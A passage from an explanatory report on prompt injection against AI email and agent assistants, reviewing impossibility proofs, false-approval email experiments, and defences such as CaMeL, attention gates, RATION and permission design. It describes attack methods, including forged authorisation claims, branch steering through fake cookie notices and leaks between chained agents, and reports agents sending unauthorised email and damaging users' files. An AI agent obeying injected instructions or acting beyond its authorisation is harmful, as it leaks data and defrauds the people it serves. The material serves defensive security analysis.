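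Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian conclude informally that any fixed policy will either admit some attacks or block some legitimate requests. They also prove a narrower version. If the genuine and fraudulent cases look identical to the agent after it reads the email and checks whatever it can, it pays the refund with the same probability *p* in both. It therefore pays the fraudster with probability *p* and refuses the genuine traveller with probability 1 − *p*, and these two probabilities always add up to 1. An agent that paid 20% of such requests would pay one fraudster in five and refuse four genuine travellers in five.

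A more intelligent model could not escape this trade-off, because the information it needs is missing. The proof doesn't depend on how language models work and would also apply to a human clerk. But it holds only where cases are indistinguishable, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian do not prove that such cases exist in every deployment. If the assistant can look up the approval in the company's expense system, it no longer has the same information for both refund emails.

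### Experiments with false approvals

To test existing defences against this kind of attack, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in a single clause. The clause claimed in one version that someone had already authorised the assistant to reply, and said in the other only that a reply from the assistant would be fine. Neither version used words typical of injections.

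Two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard classifier scored 0.43 and 0.59 AUROC at distinguishing the false claims from the neutral emails. AUROC is the probability that a classifier rates a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless email, so guessing scores 0.5. The classifiers received only the email, so they had no information about what the user had authorised.

The next test gave the emails to an assistant that could send mail. When the user had asked only for a summary, Llama 3.3 70B replied to 54.0% of the emails that contained a false claim. Meta SecAlign, a version of the same model trained to resist injection, replied to 88.2%. The false claims explain little of this, since the two models also replied to 49.8% and 85.1% of the neutral emails. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that SecAlign's training may have suppressed only its response to familiar attack patterns. Neither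 model sent anything in response to 4,300 older, human-written injections. But when asked to flag suspicious content, SecAlign flagged 54.6% of those injections and Llama flagged 89.8%.

Finally, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 attack an email assistant running on the same model, in 150 scenarios where the user had not authorised sending. The original emails with false claims had worked 0.67% of the time. When the attacker could revise its emails, it succeeded in 96.7% of scenarios, most often by making the approval appear to come from the user. The best of these emails, unchanged, also worked in 63.3% of cases on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro.

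Unlike a stranger, the attacker knew the assistant's instructions and could send up to 45 emails per scenario, though its first email worked in 61.4% of cases. Newer models may also resist better. An attack counted as successful if the assistant sent any unauthorised email, which is less serious than the theft of a price list.

Clearer instructions reduced unapproved emails when nobody was attacking. In 100 further scenarios, a colleague's message combined a permitted internal task with a request to email an outsider, which the user had not approved. GPT-5.2 sent the email in 65% of scenarios and GPT-5.4 in 34%. When the user had said that external messages needed sign-off, the rates fell to 12% and 0%.

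### What other impossibility proofs cover

Four other groups have proved limits on what training or filtering can achieve. Most considered a user trying to get forbidden output from a model, so their results need some adapting before they apply to a prompt injection in a stranger's email.

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of a badly behaved component, with weight *α*, and a well-behaved one, with weight 1 − *α*. A prompt can shift the balance between them. They prove that a prompt exists that brings the model within *ε* of the bad component's behaviour, and that the number of sentences it needs is:

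(1/*β*) × (ln(1/*α*) + ln(1/*ε*) + ln 4)

Here *β* measures how strongly each sentence distinguishes the two components. From experiments with Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimate ln(1/*α*) at 18 to 30 and *β* at 5 to 20. If ln(1/*α*) is 20, *β* is 10 and *ε* is 0.1, the result is 2.4, so three sentences are enough. In that example, the bad component has a weight of about one in 485 million. Training that reduced this weight by a factor of a thousand would add just 0.7 of a sentence to the length required.

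This depends on the model being such a mixture, with a component that behaves badly whatever the prompt. Wolf and colleagues could not extract the components from a real model, so they used fine-tuned models as substitutes. Longer protective instructions also force the attacker to write more. The theorem concerns only what the model writes. If the email assistant has no tool for sending, it cannot send an email whatever it writes.

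*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) shows that an attacker can defeat any filter that checks the meaning of a model's output if the model can encode its answers. A code could turn texts the filter forbids into texts it permits, and a recipient who knows the code can reverse it. Without information about which code the recipient has, the filter must allow everything or nothing.

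Glukhov and colleagues base a second argument on Rice's theorem. No procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour is acceptable, so no filter can do this for all the code a model might read or write. They concede that this does not strictly apply to real computers, which have finite memory. Their argument about encoded messages does apply to short texts, but it requires a model that can encode text reliably. A company could avoid this problem by letting the assistant send only messages from a fixed list, such as standard acknowledgements. They recommend treating censorship of model inputs and outputs as a security problem, with access controls and monitoring.

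Filters on incoming text have a different weakness if they run faster than the model they protect. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) describe an attacker who hides an instruction in a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but takes a set amount of computation to solve. The model has time to solve the puzzle, but the filter does not, so it can't distinguish the prompt from an innocent one.

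The proof assumes that these puzzles exist and that the filter runs significantly faster than the model. It shows that prompt filters cannot protect some models, though Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way. A company cannot infer that its own assistant would solve such puzzles. But the result gives a theoretical basis for Red Hat's warning about filters weaker than the model they guard.

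*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent, computer-checked proof about tools that rewrite prompts before the model reads them. It shows that such a tool cannot make every output safe if it leaves safe prompts unchanged and treats similar prompts similarly. If prompts are ranked by danger and the tool leaves every prompt below a threshold unchanged, it must also leave some prompt exactly at the threshold unchanged. The proof covers few defences in practice. It excludes filters that simply block any prompt that scores too high, because they treat two nearly identical prompts differently. It also excludes training, output filters and changes to the model's architecture.

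### Building a boundary into the model

If the missing boundary is a matter of design, developers can try to design one. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that gives every token two possible embeddings. The method leaves a token's embedding unchanged in an instruction but rotates it by a fixed 90 degrees in data. "Send" in the stranger's email therefore has a different embedding from "send" in the employee's request, starting at the first layer.

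This removes the exact overlap in Pant and colleagues' proof, but the model still has to learn what the difference means. Without training on attacks, ASIDE reduced the average attack success rate from 45.6% to 28.1% on one set of injections and from 14.7% to 4.9% on another. The tests used fixed attacks on small models.

*Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes controlling the flow of information inside the model instead. A language model has many attention heads, units that each set how much weight to give every earlier token. The method adds a gate to each head that multiplies the weight of untrusted tokens by a learned number between 0 and 1. The gates can almost block the email from heads that help the model follow instructions, while still letting other heads use it to extract facts. For Llama 3.3 70B, the method trains only 46,080 numbers, compared with 349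 million for SecAlign.

They tested the gates against adaptive attacks from a model trained to rewrite injections. The table shows the highest success rate that any of their attackers achieved:

| Model | No added defence | SecAlign training | Attention gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 97% | 85% | 10% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 82% | 1% |

Those are large improvements, but the true rates could be higher. The attacker that practised on the gated GPT-OSS-20B succeeded too rarely to learn much, and the 10% came from an attacker that practised on the SecAlign version. Attackers who could see inside the model still broke the gated version half the time, though they needed about three times as much computation. The gates also never close completely, and the model needs some access to an email to summarise it, so the stranger's text still has some influence.

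ASIDE was much less practical for agents than the gated models. In Shilov and colleagues' tests, it completed only 10% of the ordinary tasks in AgentDojo because it often failed to produce usable tool calls. The gated models performed about as well as the originals on most of the agent tests.

Both designs need software to label each piece of text as trusted or untrusted, which is easy for incoming email. They suit an employee who wants a summary. If he wants the assistant to handle routine customer requests, it has to act on what customers ask for in their emails, and a strict boundary would interfere with that. Shilov and colleagues limit their method to outside content that is meant as data, so it would not resolve the travel refund case.

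### Checking claims outside the model

The refund is much easier to handle if the assistant doesn't have to trust the email. The department head could record her approval in the expense system, and ordinary code could check the record before releasing any money. A cryptographic signature can prove who sent a message, and the assistant can ask the employee whether he agreed to something. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian recognise that all of these can avoid their trade-off, but each covers only some claims, and no database records, for example, whether an important client is losing patience.

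A company can also give up the action instead of checking the claim. In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) proves that, for a defined class of agents, injected text cannot cause additional leaks if the agent, on first reading outside content, permanently loses every tool the text could cause it to misuse. However, an email assistant under that rule could not reply to the mail it had read.

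Complete mitigation is therefore possible for some tasks. An assistant that pays refunds only when there is a recorded approval can withstand any false claim of approval, as long as nobody can tamper with the records. The impossibility arguments are strongest for an assistant that has broad permissions and must act on strangers' claims it cannot check.

### Trusting an agent like a colleague

The companies that build agents do not promise complete mitigation. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes prompt injection as "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compares it to scams and social engineering. OpenAI aims for an agent that users can trust as they would a "highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend". Its *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) adds that the most effective real attacks increasingly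 resemble social engineering, which fits Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's results.

Anthropic called prompt injection "far from a solved problem" in November 2025, when its safeguards had reduced the success rate of attacks on the browser agent running Claude Opus 4.5 to 1.4%. It considered even a 1% rate a meaningful risk. Its stated aim is for agents to handle high-value tasks without significant injection risk, which is a weaker goal than eliminating the risk. No attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in Anthropic's browser tests, which prompted The Decoder's headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, but some succeeded in Gray Swan's broader test.

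OpenAI's comparison with people is partly convincing. A fraudster can fool an accounts clerk with a forged approval, yet companies give clerks access to payment systems and manage the risk with spending limits and second signatures. They don't expect clerks to be impossible to deceive, so it would be odd to demand that of an agent that worked under the same controls and made fewer mistakes.

The Decoder objects that OpenAI's comparison shifts responsibility onto users, because a company can train its staff to recognise scams but only the vendor can repair a model. Vendors do train models against attacks, so the difference is partly in who does the training, but a customer has less control over a vendor's training than over its own.

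A model's mistakes are also easier to repeat than a person's. Two clerks may react differently to the same forged approval, and one of them may phone the department head. A message that deceives one company's assistant may deceive every other assistant built on the same model, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's emails often worked even on models from other developers.

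## How far can system design limit the damage, and what does it cost?

If one message can deceive every assistant built on the same model, a company has to plan for receiving such a message. It can limit what the assistant is able to do. Security engineers call these limits deterministic controls, because ordinary code or permissions enforce them and nothing the model writes can override them. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, compares two agents that receive the same injection. An agent with narrow permissions in a closed environment does little harm, while one with broad access to files and stored passwords could leak data or change the company's systems.

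### Planning before reading

CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, builds such a limit into the agent itself. It divides the work between two language models and a program called an interpreter. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain the design. Suppose the employee asks the email assistant to summarise this morning's customer emails and send the summary to his manager:

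1. A planning model receives the employee's request and descriptions of the tools, but no emails. It writes a short program that fetches the emails, has a second model summarise them, and sends the result to the manager.
2. The interpreter runs the program. It stores the emails under a variable name, so the planning model never sees their contents.
3. The second model, which has no tools, reads the emails and returns a summary.
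4. The interpreter keeps track of where each piece of data came from, so it labels the summary as derived from outside emails.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks those labels against the company's policies. One policy might forbid sending anything derived from a confidential file to a person who may not read that file.

The emails include the stranger's request for the price list. The second model may well act on it, but that model cannot search for documents and the program contains no step that does, so the stranger does not get the list. The manager may still get a false summary.

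Peters-Gill and colleagues call this property control-flow integrity. Outside text can influence which of the plan's existing branches the agent takes, but it cannot add a new one. The protection doesn't depend on recognising an attack, so an attacker can't get around it by rewording the message.

The guarantee covers the agent's steps but not the data that passes through them. If the employee asks the assistant to answer a customer's email with whatever information the customer wants, the plan has to include a document search and a reply, and the email influences what the assistant searches for. Injected text could change the search from a delivery date to the price list without adding a step, and only the policy check could stop the reply. That check can work only if someone at the company has specified who may receive the price list. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which proposes a successor, notes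 that CaMeL's policies are also local in time, so they are poorly suited to rules that cover an agent's actions across a whole task.

### What CaMeL costs

Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the loss of usefulness in CaMeL's original tests as comparatively modest. In *RATION*, Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) found a much larger loss when they tested CaMeL with GPT-4.1 on AgentDojo's simulated office tasks. Without a defence, the agent completed 86.0% of ordinary tasks and the attacker succeeded in 62.5% of attacked runs. With CaMeL, those figures fell to 42.5% and 0.2%.

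In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that switching on CaMeL's policies roughly halved the completion rate on AgentDojo's banking tasks, to 37.5%.

All three papers propose competing systems, and researchers usually tune their own system more carefully than a rival's. GPT-4.1 is also an old model, and CaMeL depends on the model's ability to write a good program. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested an extended version of CaMeL with five models and found that the cost tended to fall as the models became more capable. CaMeL also compares less badly under attack. In Du and colleagues' attacked runs, it completed 42.8% of the users' tasks, while the unprotected agent completed 58.2%.

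A better planner may not help with a task whose steps depend on what the agent finds. If an employee asks the assistant to deal with whatever came in overnight, for example, the planning model doesn't have enough information to write a program. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this a fundamental limitation. On AgentDyn, whose open-ended tasks require replanning, Du and colleagues found that CaMeL completed none of the ordinary tasks, while the unprotected agent completed 68.3%.

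### Successors and gaps

Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Such agents normally look at the screen before every click, but CaMeL's planning model must not see it. The researchers therefore had the planning model write instructions in advance for every situation the agent might meet, such as a login page or a cookie notice. The average plan contained about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for AgentDojo's tasks. The agent kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a set of realistic computer tasks.

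An attacker could still exploit the branches in the agent's plan. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The plan included a step for dismissing cookie notices, so the agent clicked on it and landed on the attacker's website. The researchers call this branch steering, and they expect any defence against it in this setting to be probabilistic.

CaMeL's protection can also fail when agents pass work to each other. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each with its own CaMeL, and asked them to message a colleague on Slack with a summary of job applicants. The applicant database contained an injected instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent kept that instruction away from its planner, but then pasted the summary into its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as trusted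 and emailed the data out.

On a wider set of multi-agent tasks, the attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL and 0.2% with a separate CaMeL for each agent, so ordinary injections seldom exploited this gap. The rate fell to 0.0% when the researchers sent instructions and data between agents through separate channels.

Smaller details can also weaken the guarantee. According to *The LLMbda Calculus*, when one of CaMeL's programs fails, the planner tries again outside the component that checks policies. The new attempt starts without any labels, even though it depends on error messages that outside data may have influenced. In *INFUSE* (2026), a simplified check modelled on CaMeL made no measurable difference to attacks on agents that run shell commands. The authors limit this result to their own adaptation, but it is a reason not to assume that adopting only some of CaMeL's design will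 give partial protection.

*CapLite* (2026), a related design for small models, includes a check that stops values taken from outside content from filling the fields of a tool call that carry authority. Removing the check raised the share of ordinary tasks completed by 5.6 percentage points, but 106 of 7,432 attacks then succeeded.

Google's Chrome browser uses a looser version of the idea, with a design based partly on CaMeL. A second model, the User Alignment Critic, checks the actions that Chrome's browsing agent proposes. Google Cloud describes the critic as isolated and highly trusted. However, the main planning model still reads web pages, and the critic is itself a language model that can make mistakes. The critic therefore adds a layer of defence but does not provide CaMeL's guarantee.

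### Simpler designs

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, treat CaMeL as one of six ways to build an agent for a limited purpose. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees with current kinds of language model. Their common principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences. The six patterns are:

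- Action selector: the model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results.
- Plan-then-execute: the agent commits to a list of tool calls before it reads outside data.
- Map-reduce: a separate copy of the model reads each document and returns only a restricted answer, such as yes or no.
- Dual LLM: one model plans and uses tools, while another reads untrusted text and has no tools.
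- Code-then-execute: the model writes a program first, as in CaMeL.
- Context minimisation: the system deletes text it no longer needs, such as the user's original prompt, before the model writes its answer.

Map-reduce would suit an email assistant that collects invoices. A separate copy of the model reads each email and answers only whether it contains an invoice, so a malicious email can cause a wrong answer only about itself.

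Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also consider an email and calendar assistant much like the company's. They expect a fixed plan to reduce its usefulness only slightly, because the choice and order of its actions should rarely depend on what strangers write. That is plausible for requests such as telling regular collaborators about a holiday, but much less so for an assistant that handles incoming requests by itself. They also warn that injected text could make the assistant hide confidential data, in invisible characters, in a reply the employee asked for.

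Meta's Rule of Two is easier to apply because it requires no new software architecture. Until researchers can reliably detect injections, an agent should have at most two of the three properties in Meta's widened version of the lethal trifecta in one session: untrusted input, sensitive data or systems, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should work under supervision. Meta gives three ways to apply this to an email agent:

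- It reads mail only from trusted senders.
- It has no access to sensitive data, for example because it runs in a test environment.
- It sends mail only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft.

The rule can be too loose as well as too strict. An agent that sends mail only to colleagues can still ask one of them to approve a fraudulent payment. The Frontier Model Forum warns that injected text can survive in an agent's memory and reappear later, so starting a new session with an empty context window helps only if the agent doesn't reload what it saved in the previous one. Meta says the rule supplements ordinary safeguards such as least privilege.

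### Ordinary permissions

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task requires. OpenAI recommends credentials that expire quickly and work only for a particular task and service. Quick expiry limits how long a thief can use a stolen credential, but it does little against an injection that acts during the task, while the credential is still valid. OpenAI also advises companies to place each control close to the harm it should prevent, so that the payment system enforces the spending limit and the network blocks unapproved destinations.

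Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues (2026), in *MATRA*, show how much the effectiveness of such controls depends on the path an attack takes. They assessed the risks for a hypothetical developer who runs an online booking business with OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant that reads customer emails, queries the customer database and can run commands. They rated likelihood and impact as low, moderate or high, then used a fixed table to convert each pair of ratings into a risk score from 1 to 9.

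In one scenario, the developer asks the assistant to cancel unpaid bookings more than 90 days old, but it leaves out the "unpaid" condition and cancels paid bookings too. Van hamme and colleagues rated this risk High, with a score of 6. Giving the assistant read-only access to the database reduced the risk to Moderate, with a score of 3. This scenario involves a mistake by the model and no attacker, but read-only access would also block changes requested by injected text. It would also prevent the assistant from cancelling the unpaid bookings.

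In another scenario, closer to the theft of the price list, a malicious customer sends an email with hidden instructions to extract other customers' records. The researchers rated the risk Very High, with a score of 9. The score stayed the same when they assumed a sandbox, a closed environment in which the assistant's commands have no network access, because the email tool ran outside the sandbox and the developer's messaging app automatically loaded images whose addresses could carry stolen data.

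The score fell to 3 only when a list of approved recipients was added and data-carrying links were removed from the assistant's answers. A successful injection was still rated highly likely, because the assistant has to read customers' emails. The lower score is valid only if the approved list keeps the attacker out, which is difficult if the assistant answers support requests, since the attacker is a customer.

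These scores are expert judgements, not measured attack rates. The scoring table also rates a high-impact event as Moderate even when its likelihood is low. To get a lower rating, the developer would have to reduce the possible harm, for example by giving the assistant access to fewer customer records.

### Limits on a whole task

A series of permitted actions can do damage that no single action would. Du and colleagues, who work at the AI search company Perplexity and two American universities, describe an injection that makes an agent repeatedly restart a service it is allowed to restart, until nobody can use the service. Their system, RATION, therefore limits both individual actions and totals over a task.

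Before the agent starts, a language model reads the user's request and extracts explicit limits, such as an email recipient, a maximum of $200 per transfer or a total of three emails. It also assigns the request to a category of similar past tasks. Each category has a list of permitted tools and thresholds for the number of tool calls, the number of calls that change something or contact a third party, and the amount of text processed. Ordinary code then checks every tool call against the user's limits and the category's rules.

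The code blocks any call that breaks an explicit limit or uses a tool that is not on the list. The thresholds work more as warnings than as budgets, because an agent that keeps trying can continue past them. RATION sets each threshold at the 95th percentile of past runs without attacks, so about one normal run in 20 exceeds it. When that happens, RATION pauses the call and tells the agent to reconsider, then raises the threshold by half.

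Du and colleagues compared an unprotected agent with one running RATION on four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Attacked runs where the attacker succeeded: no defence | With RATION | Ordinary tasks completed: no defence | With RATION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 62.5% | 0.0% | 86.0% | 83.6% |
| AgentDyn | 53.7% | 1.4% | 68.3% | 63.3% |
| ASB | 46.8% | 0.0% | 77.8% | 80.0% |
| DTap | 38.7% | 16.5% | 80.7% | 80.4% |

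RATION reduced usefulness far less than CaMeL did in the same tests, but its protection was weaker on DTap than elsewhere. CaMeL did even worse on DTap, with attacks against it succeeding in 28.4% of runs. When Du and colleagues adapted attacks to RATION on DTap's telecoms tasks, the most effective method succeeded 15.7% of the time, mostly by tampering with tool descriptions. Restoring the original descriptions before each run reduced that to 1.2%. CaMeL's planner also treats tool descriptions as trusted input, which may explain its poor result. A company that adopts either system needs to control who can change those descriptions.

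Most of RATION's protection on AgentDyn came from the explicit limits, which alone cut the attack success rate from 53.7% to 9.1%. These limits work best when the user's request is specific. If the employee asks the assistant to reply to Ana, RATION can block an email to anyone else. But a request to answer routine messages names no recipient for RATION to extract, and one email containing the price list would not push the number of tool calls above normal.

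### Asking a person

Human approval is probably the simplest remedy because the employee can see the recipient and the text before the agent sends anything, but people who see many prompts stop reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. That alone does not prove carelessness, because most of the requests are probably safe.

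Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. They were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic was also promoting an alternative, a classifier that reviews actions automatically. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands but still let about one in nine through.

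Other evidence also points to approval fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt did not make the consequences clear, for instance because it showed a command to run a script but not what the script did. The sample contains only cases where something went wrong, so it can't show how often approval works.

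*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working rather than growing trust. Vendors that treat each approval as a reason to ask less often could therefore be mistaking inattention for trust.

Fewer and clearer permission requests would probably help. Users of Anthropic's coding agent reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some rejections will be about the quality of the plan, but the higher rate suggests that people do read plans. OpenAI recommends showing reviewers the proposed effect, the data involved and the destination. For the email assistant, that could mean asking only when a message contains company documents or goes to a new address, and showing both clearly.

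### The email assistant, one control at a time

The table starts each time from the original assistant with all its permissions.

| Control | Attack it stops | Tasks lost | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to one sales folder only | Theft of personnel files and other documents outside the folder | Questions that need other documents | Theft of the price list if it is in the folder |
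| Credentials that expire after each task | Later use of a stolen key | Few, though long jobs need renewed access | An injection that acts during the task |
| Read-only access to mail and files | Sending, deleting or changing anything through those tools | Automatic replies and filing | Leaks through images or links in an answer, and false summaries |
| Approved recipients only, with no outside images or links | Sending the price list to an unknown address | Automatic replies to new customers | An attacker who is on the list, or a fraudulent message to a colleague |
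| Employee approval for every email | Sending that an attentive employee would notice | Replies while he is away | Approval without reading, and data hidden in the text |
| A plan fixed before reading mail | Actions that the employee's request did not require | Handling whatever arrives | False content in a planned email |
| A cap on emails per task | Mass phishing from the employee's account | Large mailings | One email containing the price list |

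None of the controls stops the assistant from giving a wrong answer, such as a false payment deadline it read in a supplier's email. Even a read-only assistant with no outside links would pass the error on to the employee.

The controls work better together. If the assistant can reply automatically to approved customers but needs permission to write to anyone else, the employee sees fewer prompts and has more reason to read each one. The company still has to maintain the list of approved customers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar burden with sandboxes, which are safe but need new configuration for each capability.

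### What developers give up

For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers about how they handle risks in the agents they build. Twelve described a conflict between reducing risk and keeping the agent effective. One said of an agent's tools that "the more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is". Twenty-two mentioned engineering costs, which continue after launch because someone has to maintain the controls as attacks change.

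Many had responded by making their products less like agents. Fifteen had restricted how freely an agent could adapt, for example by limiting its possible responses, and one had replaced an adaptable agent with a predefined workflow. Another team never let its agent use a confidential sales database together with Google Search, which follows the same logic as the Rule of Two. A third designed the agent's actions so that users could undo them, which helps with altered records but not with leaked data.

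Lee and colleagues interviewed people at only one company. Their counts show how many developers raised a point, but the developers were not asked to estimate how common it was. The interviews are still useful because they describe decisions about real products, where the drawbacks of a control include missed deadlines and disappointed customers as well as a lower benchmark score. Fifteen of the developers said they had limited control over risks in components that other teams had built.

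A control can also fail because people avoid it. OpenAI warns that controls that make legitimate work difficult may push users towards less governed tools. For example, an employee whose assistant can no longer answer customers might paste customers' emails and the price list into a personal chatbot account, where none of the company's limits apply.

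## Which limits can an organisation set at zero, and how should it treat the rest?

A rule that is too loose lets prompt injection succeed, but if a strict rule drives employees to personal chatbots, the company can end up less protected than it would be under a looser one. Published advice on agents differs on how strict to be and on who may accept the remaining risk.

### Published advice on the remaining risk

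The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies give the most cautious advice. They tell organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to grant them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They also suggest looking for safer ways to do repetitive tasks, or dropping those of little value.

One of their examples of an overly broad permission is an email assistant that can write to any inbox. The company's assistant sends mail only as one employee, but it can open confidential documents. If the company followed the advice literally, it could not run the assistant in its present form.

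The agencies seem to expect some organisations to go further than they recommend. They note that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, and they give detailed advice on approving high-impact actions. System designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need a person's approval.

According to the technology news site DIGIT, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, one of the six agencies, also advises organisations not to deploy an agent whose actions they cannot understand, monitor or contain. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the centre published further interim advice on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions. Formal guidance will replace that advice.

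David C, who works at the same centre, warns that a language model may not suit a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. David C also recommends a simple design rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then do only what the company would let the stranger do.

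Singapore leaves more to the organisation. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), states that some risk always remains after an organisation has chosen a suitable task and limited the agent. The organisation must then decide whether it can tolerate that risk. This is realistic, but it gives the organisation no standard for judging its decision.

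The Agentic Risk & Capability (ARC) framework that Khoo and colleagues developed in Singapore is more specific. An organisation scores each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and likelihood, then sets a minimum for each score according to its risk appetite. Only risks that reach both minimums require specific controls. In one example, a hypothetical research agent faces 38 risks, and the company's minimums are 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood. Prompt injection through malicious websites scores 4 and 5, so it needs controls, as do nine other risks. If the company treated all 38 risks as known vulnerabilities and tolerated none, it would have to mitigate the other 28 too.

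ARC has something close to a zero rule. GovTech Singapore's *Controls for agentic systems* puts controls in three levels, and teams cannot waive those at Level 0. One Level 0 control for injection through websites is a filter to detect attacks. A team that installs a filter meets the requirement even if the filter misses many attacks, so ARC's zero limit applies to the number of agents without a filter. The framework also lets an organisation register a risk for which nobody knows an effective control. The development team must then decide whether the risk is too great to accept.

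### Anthropic's four questions

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, rejects zero risk as a goal. Clinton (2026), in *Zero risk isn't the job*, argues that security leaders should make the risk from agents understandable and limited, so that their organisations can accept it deliberately. His team asks four questions about each proposed agent. For the email assistant, the answers would be:

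| Question | The email assistant |
|---|---|
| What untrusted content does it take in? | Mail from anyone who knows the address |
| What can it do, and on whose behalf? | Search documents and send mail as the employee |
| How much damage could it do? | Leak any document the employee may open, or defraud his contacts |
| Can the company see what it does? | Only if the logs distinguish its actions from the employee's |

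Clinton would probably not approve the assistant based on these answers. For an agent that handles email and also uses web search results, he recommends letting it write drafts but not send them outside the company without human review. This limit is stricter than many users would choose for themselves.

However, his company sells agents, and his method favours approving them. He tells readers to use the questions to find the conditions under which they would approve an agent, "not to produce a verdict". David C allows that there may be no such conditions.

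The answers can also be wrong. Clinton describes an agent that helps Anthropic's staff respond to technical incidents. His team decided that the agent took in no untrusted content, because it read only Anthropic's own logs and internal Slack messages. But logs often record text that outsiders have entered, and Fu and colleagues found that a coding agent obeyed malicious text in a log file about a third of the time. The team's other limits, such as preventing the agent from contacting outside services, would still have contained much of the damage from such an attack.

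### Arguments for a zero rule

A strict rule prevents exceptions from becoming normal. Willison (2025) discusses an essay by Johann Rehberger, who applies the sociologist Diane Vaughan's idea of the "normalization of deviance" to AI: an organisation relaxes a safety rule, nothing bad happens, and the relaxed version becomes usual practice. Some accounts of the Challenger space shuttle disaster blame this kind of failure. A company that leaves its email assistant running after a worrying test result may treat each month without a known incident as evidence of safety, although a successful data theft could leave little trace.

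A zero rule is also easier to enforce, because nobody has to estimate a probability first. If a policy forbids a particular set-up, a manager whose agent uses it has to change the agent or switch it off. If the policy only required staff to keep risk low, every manager could argue that their own agent was an acceptable exception, and the security team would have to win each argument separately.

### Arguments against it

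Clinton argues that refusing requests for agents leads to "shadow adoption", in which employees connect agents without telling anyone. The company then has no records of what those agents do and usually no way to switch them off. He gives no figures, and suppliers of agents have an interest in making this claim. OpenAI, another supplier, makes a similar argument. The claim is still plausible, since an employee can sign up for a chatbot in minutes, but it supports offering a safe alternative at least as much as it supports approving a risky agent.

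A zero rule can also discourage people from looking for problems. It covers only known vulnerabilities, so an employee who reports that the assistant follows instructions in emails puts the company in breach. If managers punish breaches or switch off useful tools after every report, they will probably receive fewer reports. Protecting people who report problems and giving the system's owner time to respond would reduce this effect.

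The easiest way to satisfy the rule is to not count prompt injection as a known vulnerability. TechTarget's *Prompt injection attacks* notes that the general weakness lacks CVE tracking, so a security team that counts only CVE records could report zero known vulnerabilities to its board while the email assistant remained open to injection by any stranger.

These objections are strongest when the rule requires something that staff cannot achieve. An employee who must guarantee that no injection will succeed can only stop using the assistant, use it secretly or redefine success. But he can comply the same day with a rule that requires him to remove the assistant's permission to send email.

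### Limits to hold at zero

A limit suits zero if the organisation controls the condition and somebody can check it without predicting what an attacker will do. Four limits for agents meet that test reasonably well:

| Limit | How to check it | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| No agent combines private data, untrusted content and outward communication without an approval step | List its permissions and try to send test data out through every channel | An unknown channel, or a person who approves without reading |
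| No agent has standing production credentials | List its keys and when each expires | Misuse of a valid key during a task |
| No flaw remains unpatched past its deadline | Compare installed versions with the supplier's fixes | Flaws with no fix or public record |
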